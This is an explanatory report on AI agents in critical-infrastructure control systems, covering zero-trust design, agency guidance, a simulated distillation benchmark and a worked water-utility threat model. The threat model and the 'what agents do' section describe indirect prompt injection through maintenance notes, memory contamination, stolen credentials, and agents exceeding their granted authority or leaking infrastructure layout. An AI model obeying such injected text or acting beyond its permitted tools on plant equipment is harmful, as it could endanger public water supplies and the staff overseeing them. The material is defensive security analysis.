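# Securing AI agents in critical infrastructure: threat models and zero-trust design

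## AI agents, control networks and zero trust

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a water company's pumps, a substation's breakers or a chemical plant's valves. Office information technology (IT) stores and moves data, whereas a wrong output from an OT system has physical effects. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model, usually a language model, plans and acts through software tools. Engineers have begun to connect agents to OT, mostly to read plant data or run studies, but in a few documented cases to change settings on live equipment.

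AI agents create a security problem that control networks did not have before. The designers of these networks assumed that the machines on them would run fixed programs and that the operator would know the small staff using them. An agent chooses its own sequence of actions based on whatever text and data it reads. One response is zero trust, a security design that checks each request by identity, context and risk, and does not grant access based on network location. US agencies now recommend it for operational technology (OT), but with many adaptations.

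### From the sensor to the operator and back

A pressure sensor at the base of a town's water tank produces an electrical signal that rises with the depth of the water. A wire carries the signal to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and breakers. The PLC repeats one short program, often many times a second. The program reads the inputs, compares the level with the setpoint (the target value to hold), and switches the pump on or off. The PLC can do this without a person or a network.

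The PLC also stores the level as a tag, a named data point in a control system. Operators monitor and control equipment across a site or region through supervisory software called the SCADA system, which fetches the tag's current value every few seconds. Engineers call such measurements telemetry. SCADA shows operators the value, raises an alarm if it is outside set limits and copies it to the historian, a database of past values.

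A command travels the other way. The operator sees that the tank is low before the morning peak and enters a higher setpoint. SCADA writes the new number to a tag in the PLC. On its next cycle, the PLC compares the measured level with the new target and starts the pump. The water rises, and the reading on the operator's screen rises some minutes later. The operator sees only this reading, not the water itself. Many older PLCs accept a well-formed write from any machine that can reach them over the network.

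Engineers use the Purdue model to sort these components into levels. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight partner agencies in seven countries, uses the model to show where AI is already used or might be.

| Purdue level | What sits there | In the water example | Examples of AI use |
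|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Pressure sensor, pump | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | The PLC at the tank | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or help hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | The operator's display | Models that spot early signs of equipment faults |
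| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | The store of past levels | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business | Office IT | Planning and billing | Language models and agents for business workflows, analysis of exported OT data |

In the last column, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that the operator has exported from the plant. An agent that reads live tags departs from this pattern, and one that writes setpoints departs from it further, because a kind of software that has so far run on the business network is now connected to the control system.

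A safety instrumented system is deliberately kept outside the chain. It is separate equipment, usually with fixed and simple logic, that shuts a process down when it nears a dangerous state. On a steam boiler, the ordinary controller holds the pressure at its setpoint. The safety system has its own pressure sensors, logic and fuel valve, and it cuts the fuel when the pressure passes a limit, whatever the controller is commanding.

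A safety system responds only to the hazards its designers foresaw, and it stays idle while a bad setpoint drains a tank or ruins a batch. Attackers have also targeted safety systems directly with the Trisis malware. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, lists Trisis among the tools built to attack industrial systems and recommends separating control systems from safety systems on the network.

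### How an agent works

Most agents run the same loop until a stopping condition holds. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into four steps: observe, reason, act and update.

Suppose an operator asks an agent why the water tank emptied overnight. The software around the model sends it the question and a list of tools, which might include one that reads a tag, one that searches the historian and one that writes a setpoint. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs, in this case to fetch the tank level from midnight to six. Ordinary software runs the query and returns the numbers as text. The model then processes the question, its request and the result together and generates the next call, perhaps for the pump's run times. After several rounds, it produces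 an answer or, if it has a tool that writes setpoints, a new setpoint.

The model can affect the plant only through tool calls, which conventional software carries out and can reject. Many projects now connect the model to this software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing a program's tools to any agent.

Al-Refai and colleagues point out that an agent working in a loop, unlike a model that answers one question and stops, can accumulate errors from round to round and take actions that cannot be undone. If the agent misreads a unit in its second step, every later step builds on the mistake. When several agents work together, the output of one becomes the input of the next, so a small error can spread from one agent to another.

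Learned control predates language-model agents. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and reward, usually in a simulator, until it can choose good actions from measurements. Such a controller for a cooling plant takes a fixed list of temperatures and flows and returns, for instance, a fan speed. It may choose badly, and a faulty sensor can mislead it, but its inputs and outputs are numbers that engineers can bound in advance. It does not read text, so a maintenance note cannot give it a new goal. A language-model agent accepts any text, chooses which tools to use and in what order, and may respond differently to the same request because developers usually build some randomness into such models.

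Claims about "AI in the grid" often fail to distinguish AI agents from automation with one fixed job. According to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, and automatic controls adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings. RAND's researchers modelled one very cold week in Europe and found that these building controls more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. These results are for fixed-job automation and do not carry over to agents.

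In research, some groups have put language models in the place of a conventional controller. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes several such studies. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had a group of agents watch sensor readings and adjust actuators in an industrial temperature task. In a 2023 heating and ventilation study, a model received the control objective, some worked examples and the current readings at each time step, and returned a thermostat or fan setting. Xia and colleagues (2025) instead placed the model above a production line's existing automation, where it received events as text and issued scheduling or control actions. That arrangement seems easier to secure, since the conventional controllers remain in place and can keep running the process if the model fails.

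Because an agent reads so much text, it is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text from an attacker causes the model processing it to follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attack is indirect when that text is in something the agent reads as part of its work, such as a log entry or a manual.

### What agents do in infrastructure today

The best-documented deployments on live control systems are at particle accelerators. The Advanced Light Source in California is a synchrotron, a ring that produces intense X-rays for research, and its control system exposes more than 230,000 process variables, which are equivalent to tags. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025) describes the Accelerator Assistant installed there and claims it is the first multi-agent system based on language models in a production synchrotron. Given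 one request in plain language, the assistant can find the relevant variables, retrieve their history, write and run a script, and analyse the results.

At the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago, staff have connected agents to two X-ray instruments, a nanoprobe and a microprobe, and use others to search logbooks and analyse data. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw working rules from that experience in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*. They put physical limits into the tools and advise against relying on the agent to respect them. The agent acquires images through a single tool, so it never has to move motors and open shutters in separate calls. Operators can override the agent at once, and the software can hold a call for an irreversible action until a person approves it.

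Both facilities run industrial-style control software on real machines, so they provide better evidence than a simulator. However, they are still laboratories, where a bad command may waste beam time or ruin an expensive instrument but would not cut off a town's water supply. Du and colleagues also offer recommendations from practice and do not measure how often the safeguards held.

An experiment in *Narrow and Deep* (October 2026) came closer to ordinary plant equipment. It gave an agent write access to a working air-handling system through a safety layer that allowed changes to only one setpoint per run. In one task, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving a chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. It could change only the humidity setpoint, between 3 and 7 percent. The researchers told the agent the goal but not which setpoint it could change or within what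 limits, so it could discover these only from the safety layer's refusals. A run ended after five refusals in a row or a breach of the plant's own safety rules, and the test software then restored the original setting. These supervised trials, with their built-in end, were very different from routine operation.

Judging by what they publish, electricity network operators are more cautious. RTE, the French transmission operator, has connected agents to the simulation software its engineers use for grid studies. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes 34 tools for loading, changing and testing a network model. In preliminary trials on standard test networks and models of RTE's real grid, an agent completed an N-1 analysis, the standard check of whether the grid would survive the loss of any single element. The tools act on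 a model of the grid and have no connection to its breakers. Picault and Goubet had not yet run quantitative benchmarks and write that several challenges remain before operational deployment.

An agent that only runs studies can still cause harm indirectly. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) points out that a misreported voltage limit can affect a decision about which power stations to run, and a missed contingency can lead to damaged equipment or a blackout. The tutorial therefore recommends that trusted solvers produce every number and that a separate check verify it before the operator sees it.

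Much of the rest is still only planned. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services plan to evaluate AI tools for grid operators in a laboratory control centre. It says the tools "could" bring benefits such as better-planned power shutoffs during wildfires. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is paying for AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, but a research award is not evidence that any control room uses the resulting tools.

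Outsiders also cannot easily count the AI systems that utilities have installed. New York's Public Service Commission voted in September 2026 to make the state's utilities report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due in 60 days. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as growing uses. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, has asked for a similar inquiry. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports his view that utilities there certainly use AI but that the public cannot find out how much. Neither article mentions an agent in control of equipment, but utilities have had to disclose so little that this omission is weak evidence for or against such use.

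### Zero trust as NIST defines it

For decades, organisations protected their networks mainly at the edge. A firewall blocked outsiders, but anyone logged in on the inside could reach a great deal of the network, so an intruder who got past the edge could easily move from machine to machine. US defence agencies and an industry group called the Jericho Forum began working on alternatives in the early 2000s, and John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust".

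The standard account of zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207. The defender assumes a breach, treating the attacker as already present on the network and the organisation's own network as no more trustworthy than any other. The aim is "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions", which means that each requester gets only the permission needed for the job.

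In a zero-trust architecture, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by instructing the enforcement point to open or close the connection. The requester may be a person, an application or another non-human entity, so the architecture can accommodate an AI agent without modification.

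If the water company's agent asks to raise the tank's setpoint, the enforcement point in front of the SCADA server holds the request. The policy engine checks which agent sent it, whether the machine the agent runs on has its security updates and shows no sign of tampering, what the policy allows this agent to do with this resource, and perhaps the time of day and the agent's recent behaviour. If the policy engine approves the request, the policy administrator opens a path to that resource only. Permission to read the historian would not let the agent change the setpoint, because access to one resource does not grant access to another.

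Rose and colleagues compare an enforcement point to an airport security checkpoint. Passengers are checked once, and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted equally, although the checkpoint cannot control what happens there. They call such an area an implicit trust zone and want it to be as small as possible, with enforcement close to the resource it protects. If a control network checked an agent only on entry, the agent could then move freely among the PLCs.

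They set out seven tenets, here in shortened form:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. The organisation secures all communication, on its own network as much as on anyone else's.
3. It grants access to individual resources session by session, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. A dynamic policy determines access, and takes in the state of the requester and its device as well as behaviour and circumstances.
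5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of all its assets and trusts none of them inherently.
6. It authenticates and authorises strictly before allowing access, and keeps re-evaluating trust afterwards.
7. It collects as much information as it can about its assets, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its security.

The definition refers to decisions per request, but the third tenet refers to sessions and allows the check on the requester to have happened "sometime recently". This difference hardly matters for a person at a keyboard, but an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and a check at the start would then cover all of them.

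Zero trust is also limited to deciding whether a requester may use a resource at a given moment. An agent with a valid identity and permission to change a setpoint can still choose a bad value. Rose and colleagues describe the tenets as an ideal that few organisations will meet in full, and expect most to run a mixture of zero trust and older perimeter defences for some time.

### Why a plant cannot copy the office version

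In their April 2026 guide, CISA and its partners say that applying IT-focused zero trust wholesale to OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible". They want the principles adapted to industrial plants, which differ from offices in several ways.

Availability comes first in a plant. If a system wrongly refuses a request there, an operator may be unable to stop a pump, whereas an office worker can log in again or call the help desk. Many processes also run continuously, so engineers cannot halt them to install or reconfigure a security product. The guide therefore treats emergency access as non-negotiable and suggests "break-glass" accounts, which bypass the normal checks for a limited time under close audit. It also requires every zero-trust policy change to go through the plant's formal change procedure, with engineering, safety and operational reviews, so a change that an IT department might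 make in an afternoon could take far longer.

OT devices also stay in service for decades, and many use proprietary protocols with no real security. Such a device may be unable to verify who sent a command, so the tenet on strict authentication can't be applied at the device itself. Monitoring the health of every asset is also hard, because an ordinary network scan can knock an old controller offline. The guide recommends putting compensating controls above the device and bringing in newer equipment later through procurement. In practice, a gateway in front of an old PLC could check each request on its behalf. The PLC would still accept whatever the gateway let through, so a zone of implicit trust would remain, but with only one device in it.

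Limited logging hampers both the policy engine, which needs information about past behaviour, and later investigations. If a PLC records only that a setpoint changed, the operator cannot tell from the record whether the agent, a colleague or an intruder changed it. CISA and its partners recommend collecting data that office security teams rarely handle, including engineering files, discrete event logs and process measurements.

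The last obstacle is organisational. OT engineers know what a valve does and which alarms matter, while IT architects and security specialists know about identities and attacks, and few people know both. The guide identifies remote access and emergency override as the areas where a misunderstanding is most likely to disrupt the plant. An agent tends to create the same problem, because IT staff will often choose and host the model while OT staff deal with the effects of its commands. CISA and its partners also advise against any direct connection between IT and OT identity systems, so the plant needs to issue the agent its own identity instead of relying on its office account.

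## Deciding what an agent may do

Someone must define an agent's task before a policy engine can limit the agent to the access that task needs. The operator therefore has to decide first whether to use an agent, and then how much authority to give it, meaning what the agent may change and whether a person must act before the change reaches the equipment.

### From advice to unattended control

Authority grows in four steps, shown here for the water company's tank.

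| Authority | What the agent does | Who makes the change | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only advice | Reads the tank's history and suggests a higher setpoint before the morning peak | The operator, if persuaded | A false figure misleads the operator |
| Drafted change | Prepares the exact setpoint or new PLC code | An engineer, after checking the draft | The engineer misses a fault and approves it |
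| Bounded setpoint change | Writes a new setpoint within limits that engineers fixed beforehand | The agent | The value is within limits but wrong for the conditions |
| Unattended control | Decides when to act and which commands to send | The agent | Nobody notices an error until the tank is empty |

RTE's grid-study agent has read-only access and gives advice. The air-handling trial in *Narrow and Deep* let an agent change setpoints within limits, under supervision. Unattended control by language models has so far been studied mostly in simulation.

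*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes a programming assistant for PLCs that has such steps built in as four access levels. At the advisory level, it only answers questions in text. At the code level, it displays a program when the engineer asks for one. At the compile level, the engineer sends that program to a compiler, which returns any errors. At the deploy level, the engineer confirms that the program should go to the PLC, where it runs the machine.

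The demonstration machine sorts metal discs by colour. In the example session, the engineer asks whether the plant has blue discs, and the assistant replies that it has only chrome, red and black ones. The assistant then writes a program for a sequence of discs, which the engineer compiles and deploys.

These levels rank the tools by their consequences. The engineer starts every step that has a real effect, so even the deploy level counts as a drafted change in the table above. If a developer removed the engineer's confirmation, the agent would have the same tools but far more authority. An operator needs to record both what each tool can do and who may start it.

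The safety of a drafted change depends on how well it is checked. A compiler confirms that a program follows the rules of the language, but Kersting and Benndorf note that judging whether it does the right thing requires tests on real hardware or expert review. They also had to explain to the model where the magazines of discs stood and which way the belt ran, because a list of signals and labels was not enough. They have not yet measured how often the assistant makes mistakes.

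Other cited systems give some idea of error rates. One, which used the 2024 model GPT-4o, produced verifiable programs for 68 percent of easy tasks and 42 percent of medium ones. Newer models would probably do better. Another, Spec2Control, got 98.6 percent of the connections in its control diagrams right across 65 test cases. The more accurate system may be harder to supervise, because a reviewer who sees correct drafts nearly every time can easily stop checking for errors.

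### What the security agencies advise

Six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States want organisations to give agents little authority for now. Their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never granting them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. For repetitive work, it suggests also considering other solutions, such as simplifying or dropping the process.

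An organisation that goes ahead should give the agent little access at first, expand it as evaluations allow and withdraw it after failures. It should classify each action by its likely impact and by whether anyone can reverse it, and have a person approve the high-impact ones. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. The agencies also want controls that stop an agent from moving by itself from a low-risk task to a riskier one. For example, a water company's agent that is allowed to report leaks should not be able to start closing valves when it finds one.

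This advice is hard to apply directly to a plant because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote it for IT environments and do not define "low-risk" in physical terms. Raising a setpoint by 1 percent could be harmless in a water tank and dangerous in a chemical reactor. For OT governance, they refer readers to the more specific December 2025 principles from CISA and its partners.

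According to those principles, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. CISA and its partners reason that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. They hold humans responsible for functional safety, which means protecting people and property from physical harm.

They do not forbid an AI system from controlling equipment, but they ask operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, partly because AI may respond too slowly for the process and partly because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. If an AI system updates control logic, they want certain triggers, such as a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor, to require a person to intervene. They also want operators to set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to non-AI control.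 An agent could make bounded setpoint changes under these conditions, as long as none amounts to a safety decision.

CISA and its partners want operators to ask first whether an established technology already meets the need. They give the example of a fictional operator considering AI to predict failures in an industrial generator. The operator wants 30 days' warning of a failure, 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, and it requires false alarms to be rare. Writing down these targets first lets the operator compare the AI with an ordinary statistical model and reject the AI if it falls short.

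Some OT devices now come with AI built in, so the vendor has in effect already made the choice. The principles advise operators to negotiate contracts that disclose these features and let the operator switch them off, and to ask whether the product can work on site without a constant connection to the vendor.

### Agent and conventional control compared

While the agencies urge caution, researchers are building agents that write setpoints. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) compares one such agent with conventional control on a simulated distillation column. A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, so that the lighter component leaves at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. The target was 99 percent of the light component in the top product and 1 percent in the bottom one. The column is hard to control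 because correcting one product disturbs the other.

Rosenthal kept the column, the disturbances and the random seeds the same and changed only the method of control:

- PID controllers, the standard feedback loops of industry, worked towards fixed setpoints.
- Linear model predictive control (MPC) used a simplified model of the column to predict its response and choose the best adjustments.
- An agent sat above the same MPC. Every five minutes, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the state of the column and chose new purity targets for the MPC to follow.
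- A final version added a command gate, software outside the agent that checks each proposal before it takes effect.

The main comparison therefore measures what an agent adds to predictive control, not how well an agent would do without it. To make the comparison fair, Rosenthal tried many tunings of the MPC and chose one that coped well in unusual conditions while still beating PID in normal ones.

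The tests covered 16 combinations of feed flow and composition away from the column's normal operating point. In one task, the column started with its controls in their normal positions and had to reach the purity targets under the unfamiliar feed. In the other, it started on target and had to stay there when the feed changed. The score was the 95th percentile of the purity error accumulated over a run, chosen to reflect the bad runs. The table shows the score of the agent without a gate divided by that of the MPC alone, so a value below 1 means the agent had the lower error.

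| Task | Best estimate | Upper confidence limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the targets from an unfamiliar state | 0.351 | 0.361 |
| Rejecting disturbances | 10.18 | 16.03 |

The agent cut the error by almost two-thirds in the first task but increased it about tenfold in the second. Rosenthal explains the first result by noting that the linear model becomes inaccurate in unusual conditions, where an agent can help by choosing different intermediate targets. In the second task, a disturbance hit a column that was already on target, so the MPC needed no new targets, but the agent often supplied them anyway.

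Part of that failure came from the agent's instructions, which told it to minimise the error but did not make clear that the original purity targets still applied. At one operating point, after a 20 percent rise in feed flow, the agent treated the drifting purity as a new target in 6 out of 10 runs and let the column move away from its specification. With one clarifying instruction added, it did so in none of 10 runs, and the median error fell from 6.40 to 0.126. The main results all use the original wording, so the tenfold figure may overstate the disadvantage of a well-instructed agent. However, a PID controller does not take natural-language instructions, so ambiguous wording cannot cause it to fail in this way.

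The study also tested whether a plant could skip MPC, which is expensive to set up and maintain, and put the agent directly above its PID controllers. All 50 runs at the normal operating point finished, but the plant responded worse to every feed disturbance with the agent than with PID alone. After the 20 percent rise in feed flow, the median error was 1.020 with the agent and 0.331 without it.

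A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, also did worse than MPC at rejecting disturbances, but only by a factor of 1.7 to 2. On the target-reaching task, just 33 of its 800 runs finished, and Rosenthal declines to count them as confirmation of the agent's advantage. The same caution seems right for the main model, since about 416 of its 800 runs at that task also failed. Two other models could not keep to the required output format at all.

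This is a single-author preprint about one simulated column, and it leaves out nonlinear MPC, which might narrow the agent's lead in unusual conditions. The agent's weakness in rejecting disturbances is better supported, because it appeared with both models and most of those runs finished. Rosenthal recommends using MPC for routine regulation and a gated agent only for re-planning, but has not tested that combination.

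His results also complicate the agencies' advice. The agent was worst at routine regulation near a known operating point, which is probably the lower-risk task. It did best in unusual conditions, when a mistake could be most serious and staff have the least experience to judge it by. In such cases, a drafted change may be the best compromise. The agent could propose new targets, and an operator could compare them with the current ones before applying them. A process that takes new targets only every five minutes leaves some time for that decision.

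### What the law requires

The agencies' guidance is voluntary. Binding rules vary by jurisdiction and sector, and most regulate the system's function or its connection to the grid without mentioning agents.

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The new definition of "safety component", reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers components that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them.

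The amendment excludes AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that drafts shift reports would probably fall outside the definition, but one that adjusts the chlorine dose in drinking water would probably fall within it, even if the utility bought it to save chemicals. An agent that schedules pumps to save energy is a harder case because it depends on whether a bad schedule could leave people without safe water.

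The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply to AI in critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. The European Parliament gives 2 August 2028 for safety components built into products that other EU safety laws cover. A policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, gives the same date for the exclusion of optimisation software. If that date is right, the duties for infrastructure will begin eight months before the exclusion, and operators should not yet rely on the exclusion.

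From those dates, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, and design it for logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. The organisation that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs. A utility can also legally become the provider if it gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk job. The original supplier must then normally share its documentation and the known ways the system fails. According to the text from the Future of Life Institute, this duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A utility should check for such a term before building on the product.

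In the United States, large parts of the electricity sector must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and several Canadian provinces apply them too. These standards focus on computer systems whose loss or misuse could affect the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. They predate language-model agents and do not specify how much authority an agent may have. An agent that could open breakers from a control centre would probably come under them, and the utility would then have to restrict access to it and authorise changes to its software. Authorising changes would be difficult with a hosted model that its provider updates without notice. An agent that only reads exported data would face fewer requirements, although the standards also protect sensitive information about grid systems. The standards mostly exclude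 local distribution networks and do not apply to water systems. New York's new reporting rule for utilities requires disclosure but does not limit what an agent may do.

### When to refuse an agent

An operator can settle many cases with a few questions, most of which follow from the agencies' advice and the distillation results.

1. Could a wrong output injure someone before another safeguard acts? If so, a language model should not make the decision, and engineers should use a conventional safety function.
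2. Does a controller, a fixed rule or a simpler procedure already do the job? For holding a process at a known setpoint, the answer is usually yes, and the agent may make the result worse.
3. Can staff write the whole task down as numbers and limits? Ordinary automation can then probably do it, and will respond the same way each time. An agent has a better case when the work involves reading text or re-planning in unusual conditions, provided that a person can check the result.
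4. How long would it take to notice a bad command and undo it? If the process could pass a limit sooner than that, the agent should only give advice or draft changes.
5. Could the present staff run the plant tomorrow without the agent? CISA and its partners warn that people who rely on AI can lose the skills for manual operation, so the operator needs to ask this again after the agent has been in use for a while.
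6. What measured improvement would justify the agent, and what result would end the trial? An operator who cannot answer has no basis for giving it access to the control system.

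## Drawing up the threat model

A threat model is a written account of how a system could cause or suffer harm: what the harm would be, who or what could bring it about, and by what route. The operator should draw it up after settling the agent's task and before designing the network, because it shows which connections need the strictest controls. CISA and its partners set out the main elements for OT in their zero-trust guide. With the parts that an agent adds, the work has seven steps:

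1. Name the physical harms.
2. Map the agent's inputs, tools, credentials and connections.
3. Mark where trust changes.
4. List attackers by what they control.
5. Trace paths from each point of entry to a harm.
6. Rank the paths.
7. Record the assumptions.

An invented water utility will serve as the example. Its agent schedules the pumps that fill a reservoir and makes small corrections to the chlorine dose set by a conventional controller. The reservoir can hold 5,000 cubic metres and currently holds 3,000. The town uses 500 cubic metres an hour, and the pumps can deliver up to 900.

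### Starting from the physical harm

A list of known software flaws is a poor starting point for a plant's threat model, though security teams often begin with one because scanners produce it automatically. A flaw's severity score measures its effect on a computer, not on the plant's physical process. A flaw can be rated critical even if it is in a reporting server with no route to a pump. An agent running on fully patched software can still empty a reservoir with valid commands. The list also omits weaknesses that have no patch, such as a model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document.

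CISA and its partners want operators to begin with the critical processes and the equipment they depend on. Scan results come in later, as one source among several. The utility's engineers would name four harms:

- **The reservoir runs empty.** Homes, hospitals and fire hydrants lose water. With the pumps off, the reservoir loses 500 cubic metres an hour, so 3,000 last 6 hours.
- **The reservoir overflows.** Treated water floods the surrounding ground. At full pumping the reservoir gains 900 − 500 = 400 cubic metres an hour, so the remaining 2,000 fill in 5 hours.
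- **The chlorine dose is wrong.** The utility adds chlorine as the water leaves the reservoir, so the stored water does not dilute a mistake. The first homes receive the water 30 minutes later.
- **A main bursts.** Starting and stopping the pumps in quick succession sends pressure surges through the pipes, which can break one within minutes.

The two reservoir times hold only for the present level and demand. If demand fell to 200 cubic metres an hour at night, full pumping would add 700 an hour and the reservoir would overflow in just under 3 hours. The utility therefore needs to repeat the calculation for the worst conditions it expects.

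### Mapping the agent and marking where trust changes

The next step is to list everything that can influence the agent and everything it can influence. In the utility's first design, the agent runs on a server in the office network and connects to the SCADA server through the firewall.

- **Inputs:** level, flow and chlorine readings; a demand forecast from an outside supplier; electricity prices; maintenance notes; alarm comments; operators' requests; and the agent's stored notes from earlier runs.
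- **Tools:** reading tags, searching the historian, reading work orders, writing the pump schedule and writing the chlorine trim.
- **Credentials:** an account on the SCADA server, a key for the model provider and a key for the forecast service.
- **Connections:** the link to SCADA, the link to the hosted model, and the remote access that the agent's vendor uses for support.

The utility asks who could alter each item. Trust changes wherever information or a command passes between parts that different people control. For instance, an outside supplier controls the forecast, and any contractor with a login can write a maintenance note.

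A contractor has no access to the pumps, but the model reads the contractor's note together with the operator's instructions. The note can then influence all of the model's later reasoning, as Doshi, Hong and colleagues point out in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026). One important trust boundary therefore runs through the model's input, where no firewall can enforce it. Another lies where a tool call becomes a write to the SCADA server, and the utility can put a check there.

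Agents can also leak information. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) includes in its threat model an agent that leaks credentials or the layout of the infrastructure. Even a read-only agent can do this, so it needs a threat model too.

### From attacker to harm

CISA and its partners suggest listing relevant attackers, such as hostile states, criminal groups and insiders. These labels help defenders judge motive and resources but do not show where an attack would begin. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) instead sorts attacks on agents by the one channel or component the attacker controls. Besides indirect prompt injection, it covers direct injection, in which the attacker writes the agent's task, and memory contamination, in which the attacker has already altered what the agent stored from earlier work.

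The utility also needs entries for people who control a sensor signal, a software supplier or a stolen password. It should include an entry for harm without an attacker, since the agent can make a harmful choice on its own. CISA and its partners say one risk of AI in OT is that process models drift over time and no longer match the plant.

Past intrusions help make the paths realistic. US agencies link one group of intruders, known as Volt Typhoon, to the Chinese state. According to CISA and its partners, such intruders can enter an office network and copy credentials from Active Directory, the Microsoft system that stores an organisation's accounts. If the office and the plant share accounts, the intruders can use the same credentials to move into the control network. They also use tools already installed on the machines, which makes them harder to detect. At the utility, this path would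 lead from an office password to the agent's SCADA account.

The Trisis malware suggests that attackers could also go through the safety system. The utility should therefore not assume that a high-level cut-off will stop an overflow if an attacker can reach the cut-off over the same network as the pumps. CISA and its partners do not connect either case with an AI agent, so these intrusions are evidence of possible routes through a plant, not of how often attackers exploit agents.

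Each path has to end in a physical effect. As *PLCBench* (2026) notes, a valid write to a PLC may be irrelevant to the process, or the control logic may overwrite it. For example, if the utility's pump PLC starts the pumps automatically when the reservoir is low, a false schedule cannot empty it unless the attacker also changes that logic.

Drawing the attack paths side by side shows where they meet. The US non-profit research organisation MITRE (2026) did this for the open-source agent OpenClaw, visualising the flow of attacks to find chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. At the utility, several paths pass through the agent's SCADA account, so restricting that account would weaken all of them.

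### Ranking the paths by time

Staff have less time to respond than the full time to harm, because they first have to notice the problem. Suppose the utility has a low-level alarm at 1,500 cubic metres and a high-level alarm at 4,600. With the pumps off, the low alarm sounds after 3 hours, leaving staff 3 hours to respond. At full pumping, the high alarm sounds after 4 hours, leaving them 1 hour.

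Suppose also that an operator needs 15 minutes to read the alarm and override the agent from the control room. If remote control fails, a technician needs another 90 minutes to reach the pumps, which makes 1 hour 45 minutes in all. The utility's threat table then looks like this:

| Priority | Path | What the attacker controls | Harm | Time to harm | Time left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
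| 1 | A false maintenance note leads the agent to raise the chlorine dose | Text the agent reads | Overdosed water reaches homes | 30 minutes | Less than 30 minutes |
| 2 | A stolen office password opens the agent's SCADA account, and the attacker switches the pumps on and off rapidly | A shared credential | Burst main | Minutes | None |
| 3 | A falsely high level reading leads the agent to keep the pumps off | The level signal | Town loses water | 6 hours | None, because the alarm uses the same signal |
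| 4 | A falsified forecast leads the agent to run the pumps at full power | An outside data feed | Overflow | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| 5 | With the same stolen password, the attacker switches the pumps off | A shared credential | Town loses water | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 6 | The agent delays pumping to buy cheaper electricity | Nothing | Town loses water | 6 hours | 3 hours |

Paths 3, 5 and 6 have the same harm and the same 6 hours, but only path 3 gives no warning. Another level sensor, on a separate circuit and with its own alarm, would restore the 3 hours and move path 3 down the table. Path 5 ranks above path 6 because an attacker may undo the operator's override and force a site visit, although 3 hours is enough time for that visit.

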